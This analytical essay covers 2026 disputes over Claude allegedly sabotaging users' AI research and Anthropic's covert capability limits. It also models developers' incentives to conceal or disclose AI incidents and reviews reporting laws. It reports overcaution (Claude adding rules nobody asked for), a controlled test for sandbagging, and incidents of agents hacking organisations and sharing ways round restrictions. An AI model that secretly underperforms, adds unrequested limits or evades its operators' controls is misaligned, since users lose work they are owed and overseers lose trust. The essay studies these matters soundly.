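Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the limits visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". She also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Critics who had long suspected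 that Anthropic's warnings served this purpose now had an example of the company citing a danger and handicapping its competitors.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in its system card, where its critics learned of it, but left it out of the announcement that most people would read. It also hid from users whether the limits applied to their requests. This was less serious than keeping a policy secret until somebody leaks it, though the difference would have been slight for a researcher who received a weakened answer.

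### The accusation of sabotage in November

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models "will try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for AI research. He had made an add-on called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views within four days.

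Others soon made similar accusations. A developer known as Astropulse preferred an image model built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for 4,000 steps to one built with Claude and trained for 24,000. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon inspect other projects and wrote that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ.

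Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus responded on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," according to Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026). Arbus thought some of the reports showed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made up during a long task. He advised users to ask Claude to review and delete such rules. In the same post, he admitted that Anthropic had limited some AI research on Fable 5 during its first two days without telling users, and called this a mistake. As of 28 November, Anthropic had issued no formal statement beyond what Arbus wrote, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026).

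People were using the word "sabotage" for several different things, some of which Anthropic had already acknowledged.

| Claim | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic weakened some answers in June without telling users | Admitted |
| Fable 5.2, the current model, is weaker at some AI research than it could have been | Announced by Anthropic at its launch |
| Claude sometimes changes a project against instructions and doesn't report it | Partly accepted by Anthropic as overcaution |
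| Anthropic trained Claude to damage users' AI research, or secretly weakens its answers now | Denied by Anthropic and unproven |

Anthropic addressed the second claim in its announcement for Fable 5.2. It said it had held back certain skills during training, such as speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips, so that in those areas the model performs about as well as the earlier Opus 5.5. It also said that it does not alter these abilities while people are using the model, and that a different model openly takes over for a few topics. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, replied to Arbus that silently degrading a model on work that competes with its maker is sabotage, and that refusing openly is different but also not good. Anthropic would presumably agree with that distinction, since its defence is that the present limits are open.

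### How strong the evidence of sabotage is

The accusers' evidence looks weaker considering how often it would appear if Claude were merely making mistakes. Some users reported that Claude had confessed. Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. If Claude would confess whether or not the accusation were true, its confession has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence for the accusation.

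Silent changes to a project are not much better evidence. Developers train current models to work without stopping to ask questions, so the models make many choices that the user never sees. Breunig, who runs an AI company, found that Claude had changed several variables between experiments without mentioning it, and had the same problem with OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model GLM. Breunig had not seen any accuser publish complete records or an experiment that others could repeat.

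Astropulse's comparison has a similar weakness, because two models working on one project will make many different choices, and some will be worse. A model asked to look for sabotage may also be inclined to find some. Kozloski's complaint gives the least support to the accusation that Claude protects Anthropic's business, since a dating service does not compete with Anthropic. It may have more to do with how Claude treats race, or with the overcaution that Arbus described.

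However, Anthropic's explanation rests partly on claims that outsiders can't check. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), Arbus said overcaution also occurs in models whose training had no such limits, including Opus 5.5, and in Anthropic's own internal work. Users can look for overcaution in those models, but only Anthropic can see its internal work.

In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported the first controlled test of whether Claude holds back on work that might help a rival. The experiment ran 295 Claude Code sessions with Opus 5.5. In some sessions, Claude received only the task. In others, it was also told that the code would help train a new AI model, and in some of those, that no human would check the code. If Claude held back, it should have done worse when told the code would help train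 a new model.

At first, the two additions to the instructions seemed to make Claude perform worse. Its success rate at writing faster programs for graphics chips fell from 92% with the plain instructions to 69% with both additions. But KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) explains that the sessions with both additions ran longer and that 39% of them hit the 20-minute time limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. When Du repeated the test with 36 kinds of program instead of eight, the gap shrank to 7%. The margin of error ran from 25% worse to 11% better, so there may be no difference. In a second task, Claude had to find a bug planted in the training code of a small language model. It found the right fix in all 81 sessions, though it took 19% more steps with both additions.

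Claude did more work when the instructions mentioned AI development, which is hard to reconcile with slacking. It may have been checking its code more carefully. But a model that deliberately wasted a customer's time would also take more steps, and users pay for those steps. Du's test also used a bug that was too easy to reveal a difference in quality, and it included no comparison with an unrelated task that nobody would check. Most importantly, Du did not test Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic had limited.

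Government testing gives Anthropic some support. The UK AI Security Institute found that two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. The tests did not cover customers' commercial projects, and the institute cautioned that the models could tell its tests from real use when prompted.

### Why the June limits weaken the November denial

With so little evidence either way, a reader's view of the dispute depends mostly on what they already thought of Anthropic. Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of the June limits. One reader has never heard of the limits and thinks there is a 2% chance that Anthropic is secretly weakening Claude's answers now, while another remembers them and thinks the chance is 15%. Both read the same complaints, which they consider three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. The first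 reader's estimate should then rise to about 6%, and the second's to about 35%.

Both readers then read the denial. An innocent company would certainly deny the allegation. The reader who knows of no concealment thinks a guilty Anthropic would admit it half the time, and the one who remembers June thinks it would admit it only 10% of the time.

| Belief that Anthropic is secretly weakening Claude | Doesn't know about June | Remembers June |
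|---|---|---|
| Before the complaints | 2% | 15% |
| After the complaints | 6% | 35% |
| After the denial | 3% | 32% |

The denial halves the first reader's suspicion and hardly affects the second's. Most of the remaining gap between them comes from how suspicious each was to begin with, which no denial can do much to change.

The second reader may be too harsh on Anthropic, though. In June the company published its policy, apologised when challenged and never denied what it was doing, which is evidence in its favour about how it behaves when caught. A reader could reasonably take the June episode as a sign that Anthropic is willing to weaken answers secretly, and still expect it to own up half the time. The estimate after the denial would then be 21%.

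The complaints may also deserve less weight than both readers give them, because a past concealment can produce false accusations as well as make true denials harder to believe. Developers who remember June are more likely to suspect a motive behind a bad result, and to post about it, whether or not there is one. If the complaints are only one and a half times as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, the reader who remembers June ends up with a 19% belief in the accusation, even while still expecting a guilty Anthropic to lie.

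Breunig doubted the accusations but wrote that among people working at the leading edge of AI "the trust is gone", and mainly blamed the June decision. Anthropic had reversed that decision within about a day, so users had little time to run into the limits. But users learned that Claude could give a deliberately poor answer that looked like an honest attempt, and Anthropic can't easily show an individual user that this isn't happening now.

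## How reputation changes the choice between disclosing and concealing

When a company discovers a safety incident that outsiders don't know about, it can disclose the incident or keep quiet. The choice depends on its principles, but also on how much an admission would hurt the company, how likely someone else is to expose the incident, and how much extra damage would follow if people learned that the company hid it. A good reputation affects the last three factors and can make concealment more tempting.

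### A model of the choice

Let D be the cost of disclosing an incident, including lost customers, lawsuits and a worse reputation. A company that conceals the incident pays nothing unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability p. It then pays D anyway, because the incident is public, plus a cover-up penalty K. On average, concealment costs p × (D + K), so disclosure is cheaper when:

p > D / (D + K)

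Suppose an ordinary company has a D of 10 and a K of 5, in any unit of money. The threshold is 10/15, or 67%, so the company saves money by concealing the incident unless the chance of exposure is higher than that.

A better-regarded company has more to lose either way. It might lose 20 by admitting an incident, since admired carmakers suffered a larger market penalty for recalls. It might lose another 40 if a cover-up were exposed, because the people who had trusted it would feel the most deceived. Disclosure is therefore its better choice when the chance of exposure is above 20/60, or 33%. If both companies face a 50% chance of exposure, the ordinary one conceals the incident and the better-regarded one discloses it.

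But a good reputation can also lower p, because concealment fails only if someone accuses the company and enough people believe the accuser. If there is a 60% chance that someone makes an accusation, and a five in six chance that enough people believe it, p is 50%. If the company's good reputation reduces the chance of belief to one half, p falls to 30%, and the company does better by concealing.

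| Company | D | K | Threshold | Chance of exposure | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | 67% | 50% | 7.5 | Conceal |
| Well regarded | 20 | 40 | 33% | 50% | 30 | Disclose |
| Well regarded, and people doubt its accusers | 20 | 40 | 33% | 30% | 18 | Conceal |

What the company is known for also matters. A reputation for competence mostly raises D, because the incident contradicts it, while a reputation for integrity mostly raises K. A company admired only for its engineering, with a D of 20 and a K of 5, would conceal the incident unless the chance of exposure were above 80%. A company admired mainly for its honesty, with a D of 10 and a K of 40, would disclose it if that chance were above 20%.

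It is uncertain how much a good reputation lowers p. Admired companies are often famous, and fame attracts journalists and researchers looking for wrongdoing. But documents are easy to forge, which makes a true accusation against a well-regarded company harder to prove, and agreements that keep former staff quiet lower p for any company.

The model also treats the company as one person. In fact executives decide, and one who expects to leave before the truth comes out may hardly care about K. The model leaves out the victims as well. An organisation that doesn't know an AI agent has stolen its passwords has no reason to change them, and the resulting harm falls on the organisation, not the developer.

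### Why silence is not always taken as guilt

In the model, a company loses nothing by staying silent until someone exposes it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave a good reason to doubt this. In his example, a seller of boxes of apples may stay silent about the number in a box but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should assume that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. So the seller might as well state the true number.

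Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the resulting process, which economists call unravelling, using students' grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. The silent average then falls to 2.45, more students reveal their grades, and this continues until hardly anyone has a reason to stay silent.

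Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely report their AI incidents to the U.S. securities regulator. If reputation alone led AI developers to disclose, companies would be much more open. The safest would publish their records, the next safest would follow to avoid being confused with the worst, and they would not need a law to make them do it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed two theories of why managers withhold news that would cost them nothing to release. In the one Smith describes, the audience doesn't know whether the manager has any news. In Grossman's example, buyers know the seller has counted the apples. But the public often doesn't know whether a developer has searched its records, so a developer with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never looked.

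In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have had a serious incident. Developers that search their records always learn whether they had one. Those that find no incident publish proof of that, and those that find one say nothing.

| Developers that searched | Found an incident and stayed silent | Found nothing and published proof | Never searched, so stayed silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
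|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 48 | 40 | 23% |
| 95 | 19 | 76 | 5 | 79% |

If all 100 developers searched for incidents, the public would know that every silent one was hiding something. Poor monitoring across the industry therefore protects companies that conceal incidents. A developer known for watching its models closely gets less of this protection, because few people would believe that it had failed to look. A developer that people merely like may get more, since the students in Fennis and Stroebe's study seem to have assumed that the well-regarded companies had not known about their problems.

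Grossman's result also requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them. A developer can show its logs to prove that it had an incident, but it can't easily prove that it had none. When Anthropic said in September that its search had found nothing else as serious, the public had to take its word. If a developer with no incidents can't prove that it had none, it looks much like one that is concealing them.

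People may also be too trusting even when the conditions for unravelling hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to show information to another. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' guesses about receivers' behaviour were accurate on average. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI developers, because it seldom finds out what a company's silence concealed.

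Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain. They may fear lawsuits if they delay, or want a reputation for being forthcoming. That reputation would be valuable to an AI developer that needs people to believe its reassurances, and the developer risks losing it whenever it conceals an incident.

### When an honest warning looks like exaggeration

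A company may also hold back bad news because it wants to be believed. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) showed that an honest adviser can have reason to withhold a true report to avoid seeming biased. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but doesn't want to look soft on communism.

In the model, the right decision depends on a fact that the adviser knows something about. An honest adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always pushes in the same direction. After the decision-maker acts, the truth comes out and the decision-maker reconsiders whether the adviser is honest. The process then repeats with a new question.

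For an AI developer, the fact might be whether a new model is dangerous, and a biased developer would be one that always warns of danger because it wants attention or favourable regulation. Suppose the public is 80% sure that a developer is honest, and that an honest developer's tests are right 90% of the time. If the honest kind reports what it finds, opinion of the developer should change like this:

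| The developer reports | What turns out to be true | Belief that the developer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | There was a danger | 78% |
| Danger | There was none | 29% |
| No danger | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning slightly lowers the developer's reputation, because a biased developer would have given it too. A biased developer would never have offered a reassurance, so a false one raises the developer's reputation to 100%. These figures are illustrative, but Morris proves that whenever the advice carries any information, a report in the direction of the adviser's suspected bias lowers the adviser's reputation, whether or not the report proves correct.

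The loss matters because it makes the developer's next warning less convincing. If the public thinks a danger is 50% likely, a warning from a developer it considers 80% likely to be honest should raise its estimate to 77%. The same warning from a developer it considers 29% likely to be honest should raise the estimate only to 57%. So a developer that cares about safety and expects to have something more important to report next year could reasonably leave a borderline finding out of this year's report.

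If advisers care enough about reputation, no information gets through at all. Honest advisers reassure the decision-maker whatever they have seen, and biased advisers no longer have a reason to act differently, so the decision-maker learns nothing from a reassurance. Morris doesn't conclude that concern for reputation is harmful overall, because it also makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps the decision-maker identify them. Either of these benefits or the loss of information can be the largest effect, depending on the model's parameters.

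Accusations like David Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "fear-mongering" could make an AI developer hesitate to disclose a safety incident. Similarly, a researcher who has raised several alarms inside a company may hesitate to raise another because executives have started to see them as an alarmist.

The problem is smaller for developers than for Morris's advisers, who cannot prove what they have seen. A developer can let outsiders check at least some of its evidence. Many people also suspect developers of playing down problems, which reverses the effect. Critics suspected this of OpenAI after the German wiki incident, so they would find an alarming admission from it more convincing than a reassurance. If some critics suspect a developer of exaggerating and others suspect it of playing problems down, it will lose credibility with one group whatever it reports. Morris's result is mathematical,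 so it shows that honest companies could stay silent to protect their reputations, but not how many do.

### What companies hid about cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are probably the best available comparison for AI incidents, because the company often knows about an attack when nobody else does. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on U.S. public companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed at once with attacks that companies hid and outsiders later discovered.

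| | Fall in share value over three days | Fall over a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| The company hid it and outsiders found out | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The hidden attacks cost shareholders about five times as much, but they were also more serious, according to the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records. If the whole gap were the cover-up penalty, D would be 0.72 and D + K would be 3.56, and disclosure would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%. If half the gap reflects the attacks themselves, disclosing them would have cost 2.14, and the threshold rises to 60%. We can't tell from the share prices which figure is nearer the truth, so they don't show that the companies were foolish to stay quiet.

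Amir, Levi and Livne estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. This probability is different from p, the chance that someone will expose the attack. The idea comes from Dye's theory, in which silence does the company little harm while investors hardly suspect an attack, but brings it less benefit once strong suspicion has already lowered its share price.

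The researchers could study only the hidden attacks that later came out, and those that never did may have been different. They also had no measure of how much the public admired each company, so the study doesn't show whether a good reputation encourages concealment. It does show that the companies that hid attacks had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. The model would predict all three, since analysts raise the chance of exposure and lawsuits raise the penalty for a cover-up.

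### What recalls show about liability

Jovanovic (2020) estimated how much of D is lost reputation in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*. Transport equipment companies lost up to 12 times as much market value around a recall as the recall cost them. Jovanovic treats the excess as damage to reputation, and calculates that reputation made up about 8.3% of these companies' value between 1978 and 2007.

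In Jovanovic's model, a company's reputation is the time since its last recall. Its prices and value climb while its record stays clean, so the company with the longest clean record loses the most from a recall. The model assumes that every defect becomes public, and on that assumption Jovanovic recommends a tax on recalls, combined with a subsidy for production, to make companies more careful. If companies can hide defects, the tax would increase their loss from disclosing them and give them another reason to hide them.

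Ben-Shahar's theoretical model in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005) suggests that the threat of lawsuits can make manufacturers too reluctant to recall products when they can keep what they know to themselves. This is because the public takes a recall as a confession. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it in 2001, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

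Suppose a manufacturer learns privately that there is a 50% chance that its product causes harm worth 100 to each customer. Other things cause the same harm, and if the product is dangerous, it accounts for 80% of cases. Without a recall, the manufacturer pays for that 80%. After a recall, everybody who suffered the harm sues and wins, including the 20% whom the product did not hurt. The expected harm from the next batch is 40 per customer, so the manufacturer ought to recall the product if it is worth less than 40 to each customer. But a recall also increases what the manufacturer owes for products it has already sold.

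| Past sales compared with the next batch | Society gains from a recall if the product is worth less than | The manufacturer recalls it only if it is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 | 30 |
| Twice as large | 40 | 20 |
| Four times as large | 40 | 0 (it never recalls it) |

An AI developer that has run thousands of agents with the same weakness could find disclosure harder the longer it waits, as a manufacturer does with a recall. Admitting one incident invites people to search for others. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, outside researchers searched and found the German wiki. If the developer has several more incidents to hide, its loss from the first admission is greater than D.

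*Before It's Too Late*, which models recall decisions and tests the model on the car industry, suggests that finding a defect early doesn't always make it easier to admit. A manufacturer will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early and when media exposure would do more harm to its sales. This may be because it still has most of its sales to lose at that point. Ben-Shahar focuses instead on the manufacturer's liability for past sales.

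Evidence from shareholder lawsuits seems at first to contradict Ben-Shahar. Between 1989 and 2015, many U.S. states passed laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue managers for breaching their duties to the company. In *The Boeing Lesson*, Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of data and found that companies incorporated in these states were almost 30% less likely to announce a recall, even after allowing for possible improvements in product quality. A smaller threat of lawsuits therefore led to fewer recalls, whereas in Ben-Shahar's model a larger threat leads to fewer recalls.

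The two results are consistent because the lawsuits punish different things. Customers in Ben-Shahar's model sue over the harm, and a recall makes it easier for them to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit raises D. Ben-Shahar also assumes that courts can't verify what the manufacturer privately knew, which leaves K at zero. Shareholders sue managers for neglecting a problem until it became worse, so the threat raises K for the people who decide whether to disclose. Lawmakers who want AI developers to be candid would therefore get different results from penalizing incidents than from penalizing their concealment.

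Hoffmann and colleagues found that the drop in recalls was smaller at companies that focused more on customers and at those that large institutional investors watched closely, presumably because managers there had other reasons to announce recalls.

### Share prices and the wish not to be first

A stock-market listing gives a developer reasons both to disclose and to conceal. Any financial damage from admitting an incident shows up in the share price within hours, and executives who own shares bear some of the loss. But a listed company also faces questions from analysts, possible lawsuits from shareholders, and a legal duty to disclose whatever would matter to investors. The cyberattack study suggests that such scrutiny encourages disclosure.

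Executives who know of a hidden incident could also sell their shares before the news gets out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were inclined to trade on cyberattacks they had withheld when they had more discretion over disclosure, but were less likely to trade before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required companies to report it. AI developers have similar discretion over many incidents, since they often have to judge whether a model's odd behaviour matters to investors. Anyone who later learns that executives sold shares before disclosure will find it hard to believe that the company kept quiet only out of caution.

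Developers also watch what their rivals disclose. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and her colleagues, found that one carmaker's recall tends to prompt a cluster of recalls by others (Roddel, 2021, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*). The study covered 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013, and 73% of them came in clusters, which averaged 34 days and 7.6 recalls (Ratchet+Wrench, *Study*). The company that recalled first suffered a 67% larger fall in its share price than those that followed.

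In the model, if the first company to admit an incident has a D of 10, a company that follows has a D of about 6. With a K of 5, the chance of exposure above which a company discloses then falls from 67% to 55%. A company that puts its chance of exposure at 60% would stay silent if it had to go first, but would disclose after a rival did. If every developer is in that position, none discloses first, and the public learns nothing until a victim or a journalist forces one of them to speak, as Hugging Face's announcement did in July 2026.

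Some clusters of recalls may have innocent causes, such as several carmakers buying the same faulty part. A rival's announcement can also make a company check for a problem it didn't know it had, as when Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's admission. In that case the company had put off looking for the problem rather than waited for a rival to disclose first, but a company can have financial reasons for either delay.

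### The penalty for searching harder

A company can't hide or admit an incident that it doesn't know about. If someone else exposes the incident, the company loses D and perhaps takes a small penalty for carelessness, but it avoids the larger penalty for a cover-up. The table shows the company's average loss from an incident that has already happened, excluding the cost of the search. It uses the well-regarded company from the first example, with a D of 20 and a K of 40, and adds a carelessness penalty of 5.

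| What the company does | 50% chance of exposure | 30% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, finds the incident and discloses it | 20 | 20 |
| Searches, finds the incident and conceals it | 30 | 18 |
| Never searches | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Not searching leads to the smallest loss in both columns. It is more tempting for an honest company than for a dishonest one, because an honest company will lose 20 on any incident it finds, while a dishonest one can conceal the incident when doing so reduces its loss. At a 30% chance of exposure, the carelessness penalty would have to rise from 5 to about 47, more than the penalty for a cover-up, before searching and disclosing led to as small a loss as not searching.

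Ben-Shahar's model has the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example, with past sales equal to the next batch, could pay for a study that would settle whether its product was dangerous. If the product is worth 45 to each customer, the study is worth up to 17.5 per customer to society but only 7.5 to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would refuse to pay 10 per customer for this worthwhile study, because bad results would lead to a recall, which would bring lawsuits over past sales. This result contradicts some courts' speculation that liability for defects discovered after a sale would encourage safety research.

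The penalty for disclosing incidents is worse when people judge developers by how many they announce. Suppose one developer has had ten incidents, finds nine and announces all nine, while another has had 30, finds three and announces all three. To anyone who compares only the totals, the second developer will look three times as safe. People can't learn much from the totals unless they know how hard each developer searched, and developers seldom publish that in a form outsiders can check.

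The main reason to search anyway is that a company can fix what it finds. In the table, searching and disclosing pays if it prevents later incidents that would have cost the company more than 7.5 when the chance of exposure is 50%, or more than 12.5 when it is 30%. There is some evidence of such savings in the car industry. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, covers 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and reports that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. The fall in injuries is the stronger evidence, because injuries are harder to hide, while a fall in recalls alone might mean that the carmakers had become more secretive.

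A company's reputation may also affect how much it learns from what it finds. Rhee found that carmakers with middling reputations were the worst at reducing their defects. Compared with a maker like Saab, whose reputation was close to average in 1999, the predicted rate of severe recalls the following year was about 16% lower for a maker with a better reputation, like Toyota's, and about 13% lower for one with a worse reputation, like Chevrolet's.

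Rhee also interviewed managers at four carmakers, who agreed that they had the money and skill to prevent almost all recalls and that defects came from inattention. A research manager at Ford said recall cases went to court because the company did "not admit our mistakes", not because it couldn't fix them. If that is typical, the middling makers may simply have been more willing to admit their defects.

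AI developers can't claim to know how to prevent all their models' misbehaviour, so they probably benefit more from looking for safety problems than carmakers do. If OpenAI had investigated what its staff noticed in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it might have had to announce an embarrassing but minor incident. The investigation might also have prevented the attack, which harmed OpenAI far more than the announcement would have.

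## What reporting rules and outside checks can do that reputation cannot

A company deciding whether to hide an incident weighs what it would lose by admitting it against what it would lose if someone else exposed it. A law can change that comparison without changing anyone's opinion of the company. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. No U.S. federal law clearly required Google to disclose the incident.

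### How a rule changes the calculation

Suppose a law adds a fine, F, for hiding an incident, which the company pays only if someone exposes the concealment. D is still the cost of disclosure, K the cover-up penalty and p the chance of exposure. Disclosure is now cheaper when:

p > D / (D + K + F)

The ordinary company in the earlier example had a D of 10 and a K of 5, so it saved money by hiding an incident unless the chance of exposure was above 67%. A fine of 15 lowers that threshold to 10/30, or 33%. A company with little reputation for honesty to lose can still choose to hide an incident, but a legal duty to report can make that the worse option. The duty also helps employees who want to disclose, because they can tell a reluctant executive that silence is illegal.

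Whether a fine changes a developer's decision to disclose an incident depends heavily on its size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. Losing even a few large customers after disclosing an incident could cost such a company more than $1 million, so California's fine by itself would hardly affect its decision.

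Reporting rules can also require all developers to use the same definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach and the German wiki as research, and it reported only the attack. Under a shared definition, a company that reported nothing would in effect be stating that it knew of no such incident. Readers could then compare developers more fairly, although a developer that barely monitors its models would still have less to report.

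A rule can also specify whom a developer must notify. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian breach before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
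| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | The EU has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| White House demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | The government, those affected and the public | No stated penalty |

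SB 53's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury that results from someone tampering with or stealing a model, or from a developer losing control of one. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, under the same high threshold that limits the act's whistleblower protection. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

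The EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for the law's requirement to report "without undue delay". Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

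The code also addresses the trade-off between speed and accuracy that caused Anthropic trouble in July. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company's first report needs to include only what the company knows so far, but the company must record what is missing. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office therefore has a list of what the company said it didn't know, which readers of an ordinary press release don't get.

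The White House demand came on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms its models had submitted. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force President Trump had recently formed, said that notifying and helping those affected was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement did not say how the government would enforce this. The statement cited no reporting law and instead referred to an agreement that leading developers had signed in September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The demand is broader than any of the laws, but a company that ignored it might face nothing worse than an angry administration. That can still be a serious threat to a company that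 wants government contracts.

A week later, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, defined some of what the demand had left undefined. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

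### Whether companies had to report the 2026 incidents

At a hearing on 10 August, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The attack injured nobody, and it happened during a test that prompted models to hack. The German wiki is a better candidate for a report, because the agents involved had ordinary search tasks and shared ways round OpenAI's restrictions. But Mission Local reports that the law did not cover it, and even if it had, someone would have had to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

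At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no incident of this kind had clearly met the definition in the state laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public can't easily find out because reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

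OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* confirms that the company later reported the wiki incident. Anthropic also told EU officials about unauthorised hacking by its models, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the attack caused none of the kinds of harm listed in the Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

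The EU's rules have two other gaps. The Next Web notes that the duty applies only once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on the market, so the duty may still apply to OpenAI. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say the act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the law does not apply to the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

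| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable in the EU? | A control incident under the federal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Yes |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Apparently not | Doubtful, but OpenAI reported it | Yes |
| Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Apparently not | Disputed, but Anthropic informed officials | Probably |
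| Claude's visa forms and police tip | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably |

The agencies have not ruled on these cases, so the last column applies the definition to the known facts. No law requires anyone to use the definition that fits the incidents best. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) was already using the Hugging Face attack in July to argue for better rules on sharing information.

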